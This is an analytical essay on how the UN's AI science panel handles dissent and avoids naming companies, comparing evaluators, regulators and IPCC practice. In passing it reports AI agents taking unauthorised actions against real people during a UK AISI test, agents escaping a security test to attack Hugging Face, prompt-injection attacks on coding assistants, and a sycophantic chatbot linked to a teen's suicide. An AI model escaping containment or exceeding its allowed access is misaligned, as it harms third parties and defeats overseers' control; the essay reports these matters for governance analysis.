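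Bengio has worked with some of these ideas before. The UK government described the interim edition of his AI Safety Report as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested that each working group publish its report as a preliminary draft after approving it. Outsiders could then ask why, for example, the final version left out a draft's mention of developers.

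Publishing full records of deliberation is harder to defend. Members who expect the public to read every remark may stop thinking aloud, and Ressa counts confidentiality among the Panel's protections against interference. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' responses after a report is finished. As a compromise, the Panel could do the same and add vote counts, while keeping its meetings private.

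### Consensus that reports its dissent

The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore defend this kind of openness in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists. If the public expects unanimity, scientists have a motive to hide their disagreements, which misleads the public about what they think. In their view, a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it. A minority improves that deliberation when the majority has to answer its arguments rather than dismiss them.

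Beatty and Moore propose "deliberative acceptance", in which members agree to let a position stand as the group's because they have debated it properly, even if some still think it is wrong. The group then reports how far its members agree. The UN Panel already does the first part, since members may sign a text without believing every sentence, but it does not report how far they disagree.

The absence of reported dissent is informative only if a panel would probably have reported any. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the members agreed on a finding and that they were split. If the Panel prints the same text either way, she learns nothing from it about whether they agreed. If the Panel instead reports a real split four times out of five and never invents one, she can be about 83% confident that the members agreed when she sees no dissent.

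### When interested parties use dissent

Companies can exploit published disagreement. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and a lobbyist for a chatbot company could use a minority statement to create doubt too. She could quote four members of the Panel instead of refuting the other 36. Journalists might give both sides equal space, and a minister who wanted to delay could point to the split.

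Leaving disagreements out of the text does not remove this danger. Under the current disclaimer, the lobbyist can suggest that the experts privately doubt any finding she dislikes. If votes were published, she could say this only about findings the experts disagreed on. Hidden disputes can also leak, and a member who complains to a newspaper after the launch may do more damage than a paragraph describing the dispute in the report.

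Readers are less likely to mistake four dissenters for half of the experts if the Panel prints the numbers on each side, requires dissenters to cite evidence and lets the majority respond. Some readers will still see only a headline about divided scientists, and experiments could test how much trust the Panel would lose among them.

The danger would be greatest if the dissenters had undisclosed ties to the industry. An employee of a chatbot company might be right that the evidence is weak, but readers should know where she works and whether she owns shares before they decide how closely to check her argument. The UN should therefore publish members' interests before the Panel prints its first minority statement, or at the latest on the same day.

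## The case for leaving the naming to courts, regulators and evaluators

If UN Panel members published their interests, readers could learn that one of them works for Company X, but not whether Company X worsened anyone's depression. A fourth position is that the public should learn which companies cause harm, but not from a panel that reviews published research.

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, made the underlying argument, though about American agencies rather than the Panel. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they pointed out that when a plane crashes, government investigators can compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. They want a federal body with similar powers over AI incidents, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board.

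### Records, replies and standards of proof

The Panel cannot compel evidence, so it would often be accusing Company X on the basis of other people's partial information. Even the Safety Board, which has a company's records, keeps its findings separate from questions of liability, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. That bar would not apply to a statement by the Panel. A lawyer suing Company X could present the statement as the agreed view of forty experts, even though none of them had seen the company's files.

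Company X would also have little chance to defend itself. The Panel has no procedure for showing a company a finding before publication or for hearing an appeal afterwards. The company probably could not sue either, because UN experts on mission are immune from legal action over what they say or write in that role. In the 1990s, companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN rapporteur on the independence of judges, over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune.

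Courts also apply a known standard of proof. In most civil cases a claimant must show that her claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence. The Panel has not published such a standard.

But a harmful company can go unnamed under a court's standard of proof. Suppose that 9 in every 100 teenagers who use Company X's chatbot become depressed, against 6 in every 100 similar teenagers who use other chatbots. If nothing else differs between the groups, the design accounts for three of the nine cases, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of the nine teenagers is one in three. On these figures alone, each would lose in court, although Company X had made 3% of its teenage users ill. To win on such statistics alone, a claimant would have to show that the design more than doubled the risk. Scientists and regulators can act on the total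 harm, so courts alone could not do all the naming.

These reasons also apply much less to the sentence about developers as a group, which needs only published research and accuses no single firm.

### Evaluators and the incidents of summer 2026

Technical evaluators have come closest to putting this position into practice. In August 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised and potentially harmful action against real people and organisations during one of its tests. It counted 19 such actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no real-world harm, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. Anthropic publicly thanked the institute and said it would investigate for itself, and OpenAI published its own details.

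Readers could still misuse the numbers. The institute ran the test 122 times across several models, so comparing 17 with two is fair only if both models had a similar number of runs. It had also switched off some of the OpenAI model's safeguards. And it was reporting on an accident in its own test, in which it had given the agents internet access.

METR's investigators also named a company, OpenAI, whose agents had escaped a security test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's premises. They say OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

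American politicians wanted more, and the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited in a letter a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week of the operation. The Office of Representative Casar complained in another letter that six supervised days for "hand-picked investigators" are no substitute for public release. According to The Decoder, METR itself thinks a thorough investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models involved.

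METR has been unusually frank about how depending on companies' goodwill affects its work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and unpublished information. The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and any of them could have left the project without METR telling the public. METR says that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

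A court would be free to make such comparisons, and a witness could not silently withdraw halfway through a trial. But METR did not lose its access to OpenAI after naming the company. In October, two months after the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI may have agreed to the test before the report came out, and METR's caution may have helped it keep access. Still, the case weakens the argument that any assessor who names a company will lose its cooperation.

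### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near misses, run by a non-profit, whose editors find most cases in news reports. Its entries identify an "alleged" developer and an "alleged" deployer, the company or person that put the system to use. The editors can therefore publish names quickly, but readers learn only who has been accused, not whether the accusation is true.

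The OECD's incident monitor has even less authority. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (OECD, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, but an AI system generated the summary, and the OECD warns readers in a notice above it not to report the contents as its official view. This disclaimer lets the OECD, which has 38 member countries, publish company names without endorsing what the entry says about them.

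Databases are still useful for finding patterns. If forty entries describe similar failures in products from six companies, researchers know what to study and regulators know which companies to question. But journalists cover American companies and English-language products more than others, so a count of entries partly measures press attention.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, grades nine companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic came first with a C+, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The underlying scores were 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came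 fourth. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, with Mistral last.

The grades draw on public data and information from the companies. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and accountability, information sharing, and existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Fortune (2025) reported that a panel of academics and governance experts assigned the grades for the previous edition, and that five of the eight companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute printed companies' answers alongside its evidence, which gave them a limited form of reply (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

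If a panel relied on published evidence, the most open companies would attract the most criticism. The Index also partly solves this problem by scoring information sharing as a separate category, so a company can lose marks for staying silent.

However, a low grade does not identify anyone as responsible for a particular harm, which is the kind of naming at issue here. Mistral's F reflects how reviewers judged its policies, testing and disclosure, not whether its models have hurt more people than Anthropic's. A small company with harmless products could fail for lack of paperwork. The reviewers also have to decide how much weight to give existential safety relative to current harms, and governments disagree about that. If the UN Panel issued such grades, it would quickly lose the neutrality its co-chairs value.

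### The European Commission and the FTC

Regulators have stronger powers but had published fewer results by the autumn of 2026. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that the Commission can have models withdrawn or recalled and is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' accounts.

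The European Commission used these powers within weeks. In late August its AI Office sent more than 30 companies requests for information about copyright and the safety of their models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as legally binding. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls the requests a signal of active enforcement.

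But the Commission did not publish the companies' names, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reported. In October it was still reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The secrecy is defensible, because a request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. The Act also requires the Commission to share its preliminary findings with a company and hear its response before fining it. Meanwhile, governments outside the EU will have to wait to learn which companies are of concern.

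The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was more open about its targets. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC is looking into unfair or deceptive conduct and possible harm to consumers, and that its investigations can lead to civil penalties. The FTC later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which adds that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer protection law. Congress can also issue subpoenas. Senator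 Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and complained that the company had redacted important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

None of this is a finding yet. When the FTC confirmed its investigation, it had not said whether anyone had broken the law (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Such cases often end in settlements in which the company admits nothing, and families who sue over chatbot deaths may also settle before a judge rules. After a settlement, the public knows whom the authorities accused but may never learn what the records contained.

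In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had processed personal data unlawfully and had no working system for checking users' ages. The authority did not decide whether Replika had harmed anyone's mental health, because data protection law did not require it to. Regulators name companies for breaking rules, so they may never name a company that causes harm without breaking one.

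### Human-rights investigators at the UN

Human-rights bodies within the UN have been naming companies for years. In 2017 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states, set up a fact-finding mission to investigate atrocities in Myanmar. The investigators reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate there, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Myanmar's government refused to let them into the country, and Facebook did not give them figures on hate speech there. They relied on other evidence, including 875 interviews, and required reasonable grounds for their conclusions, a lower standard than a court's. Facebook later agreed that it had not done enough.

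The Myanmar investigators identified a company, apparently correctly, without the power to compel records, which suggests that naming does not require that power. Unlike the UN Panel, they had been instructed to establish the facts of a particular situation and had the staff to interview witnesses.

The UN Human Rights Office also keeps a list of companies involved in Israeli settlements. Before publishing 112 names in 2020, its staff wrote to the companies and considered their replies. In 2023 they removed 15 companies that no longer met the criteria. The first list took almost four years to produce, and a panel that reports to governments every year on fast-moving technology could not work at that pace.

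This kind of naming also carries political risks. In 2025 Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur, accused dozens of companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, of supporting Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. Days after she presented her report, the United States imposed sanctions on her, partly because of letters she had written to American companies. Her subject was far more divisive than chatbot design, so the Panel might not face the same reaction. But its members depend on governments for their terms, and some work for companies they might have to name.

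### Harms that no investigator examines

Leaving the naming to courts, regulators and evaluators works only if they do it. The four companies in METR's report are all American. UK AISI gets advanced models through voluntary agreements, so a developer that signs none can avoid its tests, at least until it releases a model. The FTC answers to one government, and its chairman also sits on a White House AI task force that, according to Engadget, seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. Chinese officials would have reason to doubt an FTC finding against a Chinese company, and American officials would doubt a Chinese regulator's finding against an American one.

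A health ministry in Ghana can read the British and American reports free online, but it cannot decide what the investigators examine. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Twi, which millions of Ghanaians speak, testers in London may never notice. Ghana may lack the staff to test the model or the market power to make its developer answer questions. For such a government, leaving the naming to regulators can mean that nobody names the company. Myanmar was in this position in 2018, and it took international investigators to name Facebook.

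This is the position's main weakness, but it does not mean the Panel should investigate. Its forty experts work part-time and must produce a report every year, so they could not examine a Ghanaian case properly either. They could report that nobody has examined it, which would at least stop ministers from taking the lack of findings as evidence of safety.

### Citing findings made by others

A panel could take a middle course by citing findings that name the parties involved, from bodies that have investigated, without making accusations of its own. The UN Panel's first report came out before the summer's incidents, so its 2027 report is the first that could cite findings about them. Resolution 79/325 does not forbid this. The members would have to describe each finding's status accurately, as in these examples.

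| Status | Example | What the Panel could write |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | Lawsuit by eight US states | "Eight states allege that OpenAI broke consumer protection law." |
| Open investigation | FTC subpoenas | "The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and has announced no findings." |
| Evaluator's finding | UK AISI's report | "UK AISI attributed 17 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol." |
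| Regulator's decision | Italian fine | "Italy's data protection authority fined Luka for breaking data protection law." |

Each entry would need the company's reply and a note on the evidence's limits, such as the unknown number of runs per model in the British test. The Panel would also need a way to correct its online text between reports, because a court may overturn a fine months after the Panel has cited it. It should also list the companies that no evaluator could examine. Otherwise, developers that cooperate with METR and UK AISI would appear in the report, while more secretive ones would seem to have no problems.

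The hardest task is choosing whose findings to cite. If members accepted British findings and ignored Chinese ones, they would be taking sides between governments. If they accepted every state's findings, a government could have its regulator accuse a foreign rival and get the accusation repeated in a UN report. Members could avoid both problems by judging how a finding was reached rather than which country it came from. They might require that the investigators published their evidence, let the company respond and were free to reach the opposite conclusion. That test would also exclude some findings from democracies, including settlements with no published evidence.

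Any recusal rule should cover members who work for a named company or for any of its competitors. The Panel would do best to agree on all of these rules before the European Commission or the FTC announces its first decision, because afterwards members would know which company each rule protected.

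## What the UN report names and what it leaves unnamed

Critics of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI say that its members describe harms without saying who is behind them. The critics are right about particular companies. In the Preliminary Report, the members name 14 companies, 15 AI products and 14 states, but hold none of them responsible for a harm. They do assign responsibility to developers or companies in general, but mostly when they write about power or testing, and seldom when they describe an injury.

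### An inventory of names

The counts cover everything from the executive summary to the final section, including charts, boxes and footnotes. They exclude the reference list, the lists of members and donors, the source lines under charts, and a legal note about borders. They also exclude organisations that are not companies, such as METR. Goldman Sachs is excluded because it appears only as the author of a forecast. A company name that appears only within a product name, as in DeepSeek-V3 or YandexGPT, counts as a product.

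Each name is classified by the subject of the passage it appears in. Market position covers size, such as sales, spending, users or market share. Capability covers what a system can do, including damage it might do in future. Benefit covers credit for something useful, and harm covers injuries, losses or violations of rights that have already happened. A name that appears under two subjects is counted under both.

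| Context | Companies | AI products | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market position | 13: Amazon, Anthropic, ASML, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, TSMC, xAI, Z.ai | 4: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini | 2: China, United States |
| Capability | 1: Anthropic | 1: Mythos | 0 |
| Benefit | 1: Mistral AI | 10: AlphaFold, BLOOM, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Falcon, Gemma, GigaChat, Llama, Qwen, YandexGPT | 10: China, India, Japan, Kenya, Republic of Korea, Russia, Rwanda, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates, United States |
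| Harm, as the party responsible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm, as the place where it happened | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5: Eritrea, Ethiopia, Romania, Türkiye, United States |
| Other | 1: Hugging Face, as a source of data for a map | 0 | 1: Denmark, where AI had almost no effect on jobs |

Ten of the 14 companies appear in one pair of charts about spending and revenue. The open models were the hardest to sort. The members list them in a box where they call open-source AI a "critical pillar" of modern technology, so the models count as benefits. Some could equally go under market position, but moving them would not fill the empty row.

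Anthropic comes closest to that row. In a box on dangerous cyber capabilities, the members describe how the company's Mythos model and others like it found security flaws that people had missed for decades. They warn of what attackers could do with such a model, but they report no attack and note that developers have restricted access. When a reporter at the launch asked about checks on new models, Ressa pointed to this box and said, "The facts are there," according to the United Nations transcript.

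The same box names OpenBSD, FFmpeg, the Linux kernel and Mozilla Firefox, none of which is AI. These are the only products whose defects the Panel identifies by name, and all four are open source. An FFmpeg volunteer could reasonably ask why the Panel named FFmpeg over a 16-year-old bug but did not name the chatbot described in its box on a teenager's death.

### The lawsuit behind the chatbot box

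In that box, titled "Fatalities linked to sycophancy", the members describe a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after an "engagement-driven AI model" had drawn him into a sexual fantasy. They cite his mother's testimony to the US Senate, and the reference gives her name, Megan Garcia. The report does not name the company, Character.AI, even in the references.

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024. She sued that October and later told Congress that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death case against an AI company over a suicide, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. She alleged that the company had failed to protect her son from an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and had not responded adequately when he wrote about harming himself. Citing court documents, Duffy (2026) reports in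 *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the chatbot urged him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. The Panel quotes the same exchange.

In January 2026 Garcia reached a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI in 2024 and hired both founders. According to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, the Florida filing described the agreement as a "mediated settlement in principle", which the parties still had to finalise and submit for court approval. They did not disclose the terms. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas.

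Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, Dupré (2026) reported on 13 October in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In the United States, bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but not those against its co-defendants, so families with open cases may have to seek compensation from Google or the founders. Because the terms of the January settlement are secret, outsiders cannot tell who was to pay Garcia or whether the bankruptcy puts any of the money at risk.

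No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, so the Panel had good reason not to write that Character.AI caused it. But the members could have written that Garcia sued Character.AI and that the company agreed to settle before trial. Both facts had been in the newspapers for six months.

The members left the company unnamed but were less careful with the accusation against it. They attribute the story to the mother's testimony, then state in their own voice that the system failed to suggest professional help or alert a guardian, although these were allegations in court. The reader gets one side's account without the company's reply, which the members would probably have felt obliged to include if they had named the company.

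Leaving out the name also affects other companies. The members call sycophancy "an industry-wide challenge" just before they tell the story, so a reader may suspect any firm that makes companion chatbots. A competitor that had built a crisis alert into its product could not show that the story was about another company.

### Three elections without names

Panel members treat elections similarly. In a box on deepfakes, they report that someone cloned the voice of "a sitting Head of State" for automated phone calls urging people not to vote in a primary. The references name Joe Biden, New Hampshire and Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in 2024, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in June 2025.

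This case is hard to explain as caution about unproven claims. Kramer's calls imitated Biden's voice, so naming Biden would have accused nobody. A regulator had already held Kramer responsible, and the members could have reported both the fine and the acquittal in one sentence.

The box also covers a presidential election in which "the platform" reportedly showed test accounts far more content supporting one candidate than his rival. The platform was TikTok, which is named in the title of the cited study by the campaign group Global Witness. The candidate was Călin Georgescu, who unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's election in November 2024. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election in December, and the European Commission opened an investigation into TikTok the same month. The Panel mentions Romania only in a footnote about the court.

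The members report both sides of this case. They write that the platform disputed the findings, that the legal dispute continues, and that amplification was only one contested factor. Naming TikTok would have been just as fair and more useful, since an election official needs to know which platform to question.

The members also do not name the country that held an "earlier parliamentary election" in which a fake recording of an opposition figure spread shortly before the vote. The description fits Slovakia in September 2023, when a fake recording of Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, circulated two days before polling.

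### Good news without names

The empty row in the table makes the Panel look worse than it should, because its members often leave names out of favourable claims too. They report that AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that causes blindness, but don't mention that Google developed the system. They also don't name a chatbot for health workers in Rwanda, although its name, Mbaza, is in the title of the paper they cite.

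The report also doesn't name a health assistant that reached 93% accuracy in deciding what care patients needed, against 85% for "a comparable foreign solution". The web address in the reference shows that the assistant belongs to SberHealth, part of the group of the Russian bank Sberbank, where one Panel member is a managing director. Nothing suggests that he wrote the sentence or asked for it. But leaving out a name can hide a possible conflict of interest as well as who was at fault. If the report had named the product, readers could have noticed the connection and checked the claim more carefully.

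Sometimes a missing name makes a claim broader than its source. The Panel presents the 75% figure on AI-written code as a fact about developers in general, but the only reference it gives is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

### Responsibility without company names

Salvaggio's complaint that the Panel erases human responsibility goes too far if it applies to the whole report. Besides the lines already discussed on design decisions and engineered persuasion, the members write that many choices about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and that the assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". They also warn that competition between corporations and countries causes a "race to the bottom", and write that teaching people about AI is no substitute for "developer responsibility".

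All of these sentences identify a kind of actor, and some also identify a cause, so they make clear that people build AI. Bengio made the same point at the launch, saying that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under society's rules and incentives. He added that building AI to be honest may not be the most profitable approach.

The statement that design and deployment decisions are the "primary drivers of harm" comes from the chapter on human rights, information and democracy, and refers to systems that influence people by targeting them, amplifying content or shaping their behaviour. The members do not say that such decisions are the main cause of job losses or cyberattacks, so critics and defenders who quote the line as a claim about AI in general overstate its scope.

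The wording also changes when the members turn to particular victims. In the passage on safety tests, they name companies as the designers of the methods others use to judge them. But in the box on the boy's death, they write that "the system failed to break character", as if nobody had decided how it should respond to a child in distress. Critics therefore have a stronger case about the boxes than about the report as a whole.

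### The AI Safety Report's wording

The UN Panel's Preliminary Report agrees with the AI Safety Report on safety testing because it draws on that report, and cites it, for its passage on companies that test themselves.

The reports differ more in their treatment of mental health. The AI Safety Report cites OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of an acute crisis, such as psychosis or mania, in a given week. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 490,000 people. The report adds that it is unclear whether chatbots cause such problems, because people who are already ill may use them more.

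The AI Safety Report therefore named a product alongside a sign of harm without accusing its maker. The UN Panel made a stronger claim about harm but named no product. The ChatGPT figure is more useful to a health ministry, which can ask OpenAI how it counted and ask other companies for the same number. It also shows that a panel with the same chair and a similar rule against recommending policy can name a product in this context. However, OpenAI had volunteered the figure, while Character.AI was defending itself in court, so the comparison does not show how the AI Safety Report's experts would have handled Garcia's case.

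### Possible reasons for the omissions

The Panel plausibly left out Character.AI and TikTok for lack of proof, but that does not explain why it named no products in its warning about AI coding assistants. The Panel says attackers could trick widely used assistants into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It cites a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues tested and named two products, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The Panel could have repeated those names without relying on anybody's allegation.

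Diplomatic caution would explain why the Panel puts Romania in a footnote and refers to Biden only as a head of state. It may also explain why the Panel places NVIDIA "in the United States" but the Taiwanese company TSMC "in East Asia", since China claims Taiwan as its territory and the UN does not treat it as a state. However, the Panel also places the Dutch company ASML only "in Europe", so the TSMC wording may have another reason. Diplomatic caution does not explain well why the Panel left out Character.AI, a start-up that few governments would have defended.

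The Panel may have left names out of the India, Rwanda and SberHealth examples because UN bodies often avoid brand names so as not to seem to advertise. Its disclaimer about endorsement reflects the same worry. But its members did not avoid brand names consistently, since they name AlphaFold when praising its predictions of protein structures and Mythos when describing its ability to find flaws.

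The members also wrote the report in a hurry, "in about a month and a half", as Ressa told reporters, and its inconsistencies show it. A comparison of old and new jobs starts in 1945 in the executive summary but in 1940 in the economics chapter. The members call the Romanian annulment the first of its kind "in history" in the box and the first "in European history" in the footnote. Naming a company in connection with a death takes more work than naming it in a chart, because somebody has to check the court record and ask for a reply. A rushed panel could therefore leave out the names of those responsible for harms, while keeping other names, without intending to protect anyone.

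One sentence shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. The members warn that criminals could misuse open models, and cite a 2025 Anthropic report on a cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic said the attackers had used Claude, its own closed model, and that it believed the Chinese state was behind them. The Panel mentions neither Claude nor China, and the source does not support a point about open models. The sentence would read the same whether the members wanted to avoid offending China, doubted Anthropic's attribution, or added the reference in a rush without checking whether it fitted.

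The final text alone cannot show why the report doesn't name Character.AI, and the Panel has published neither the drafts nor the comments on them. An early draft that included the name would show that somebody removed it, and the comments on that draft might show why. Instructions to avoid brand names would support the explanation that the omission was a matter of house style.

Its next publications will provide some evidence of why it leaves companies unnamed. The members plan a thematic brief on AI and child safety, and could spend more time on it than they had in the spring. If they describe Garcia's case again without naming the company, haste will be a much weaker excuse. The summer's security incidents will test the explanation that the allegations were unproven, because OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly acknowledged what their models did. If the 2027 report describes the attack on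 Hugging Face as the work of "AI agents" from an unnamed developer, lack of proof cannot be the reason for the omission.

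## Whether consensus and government approval weaken findings

Some of the names missing from the Preliminary Report could have been left out because of haste, house style, diplomacy or thin evidence. The need for agreement could be another cause, since forty people can settle an argument over a sentence by making it vaguer. One report is not enough to test this, but the IPCC has published climate assessments since 1990, and researchers have compared them with later measurements and with earlier drafts. The scientists who write an IPCC summary must agree on it, and then governments must agree to approve it. The UN Panel's reports need only the scientists' agreement, so evidence about government approval may not apply to them.

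### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each of the Panel's 40 members independently has a 95% chance of accepting a sentence. The chance that all 40 accept it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least 36 accept it is about 95%.

| Chance that each member accepts | All 40 accept | At least 36 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 1 in 7,500 | 8% |
| 95% | 13% | 95% |
| 98% | 45% | More than 99% |

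A sentence that nearly every member supports will often fail if one objection can block it, but will almost always pass if up to four members are allowed to dissent. The UN Panel's unspecified "sufficient majority" seems closer to the second rule.

Real members share studies and defer to specialists, so they don't decide independently. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 40 members form four groups of ten, and that each group votes as a bloc, independently of the others, with a 95% chance of accepting the sentence. The chance that all 40 accept it rises to 81%. But the chance of getting at least 36 votes falls to 81%, because a single objecting group leaves only 30. Shared views therefore make unanimity much easier to reach and near-unanimity harder.

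Discussion changes the numbers again, because members can persuade one another or rewrite the sentence. Someone who rejects "chatbots have worsened depression in some teenagers" may accept "chatbots may worsen depression in some teenagers", so the group can keep a sentence by weakening its claim. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, an article co-written by a lead author of an IPCC health chapter, suggests that something similar happens at the IPCC. It describes three rounds of drafts and comments, and warns that authors may respond to criticism by avoiding clear statements.

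The need for agreement would, by itself, make a panel vague about good and bad news alike. A sentence predicting that AI will create more jobs than it destroys would need the same votes as one predicting mass unemployment. To show that panels understate risks, critics need evidence that the panels' errors tend in that direction.

### Sea level in the 2007 climate assessment

The best-known evidence comes from the IPCC's 2007 projection that the sea would rise by between 18 and 59 centimetres by 2100. Most of the projected rise came from water expanding as it warmed and from melting glaciers. Satellites and field measurements had recently shown parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models predicted. The scientists did not trust those models to forecast the ice flow, so they explicitly assumed that it would stay roughly constant.

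In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) used the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projection as their main example of how seeking agreement can hide extreme possibilities. According to extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, they pointed out that the new range was narrower than the one in the 2001 assessment and had a lower maximum, although scientists had just learned that their models were missing something important. The 2007 summary did not mention the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The long chapters explained the gaps, but policymakers mostly read the summary and remember its numbers. The IPCC could have asked ice experts for their individual estimates and published the spread.

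*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a reply in the same journal, called several of these statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the scientists to understate the risk. Several of the assessment's authors later told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. This may well be true, since the studies that estimated the missing ice were new and most had not yet passed peer review.

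The scientists agreed that they couldn't put a number on the most dangerous part of the rise, so they published a number for the rest. They were honest about this, but a reader in a hurry would still take that number for the whole rise. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Consensus delayed the IPCC's warning by several years but did not prevent it. In 2021 the IPCC, still working by consensus, put the likely rise by 2100 at up to 1.01 metres under very high emissions and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres.

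### Erring on the side of least drama

Michael Oppenheimer, the critique's first author, later looked for a wider pattern with Brysse, Oreskes and a third colleague. *Climate change prediction* (2013) proposes that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". It argues that because scientists value restraint and dispassion, they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a reassuring one. This hypothesis predicts that panels will tend to understate risks, whereas the arithmetic of agreement doesn't predict the direction of their errors.

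Part of the evidence comes from earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. None of the IPCC's projections included greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, which contains more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC's temperature projections were more accurate, and warming after 1990 fell in the upper part of the projected range.

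The researchers also interviewed scientists who had studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, a co-discoverer of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate outcomes were worse than the figures in IPCC reports. He explained this by the "crying wolf principle", under which people stop listening to anyone who raises too many false alarms.

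Ozone scientists had reason to worry about being accused of alarmism. In February 1992, researchers at NASA warned that a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and her co-authors know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for being too calm.

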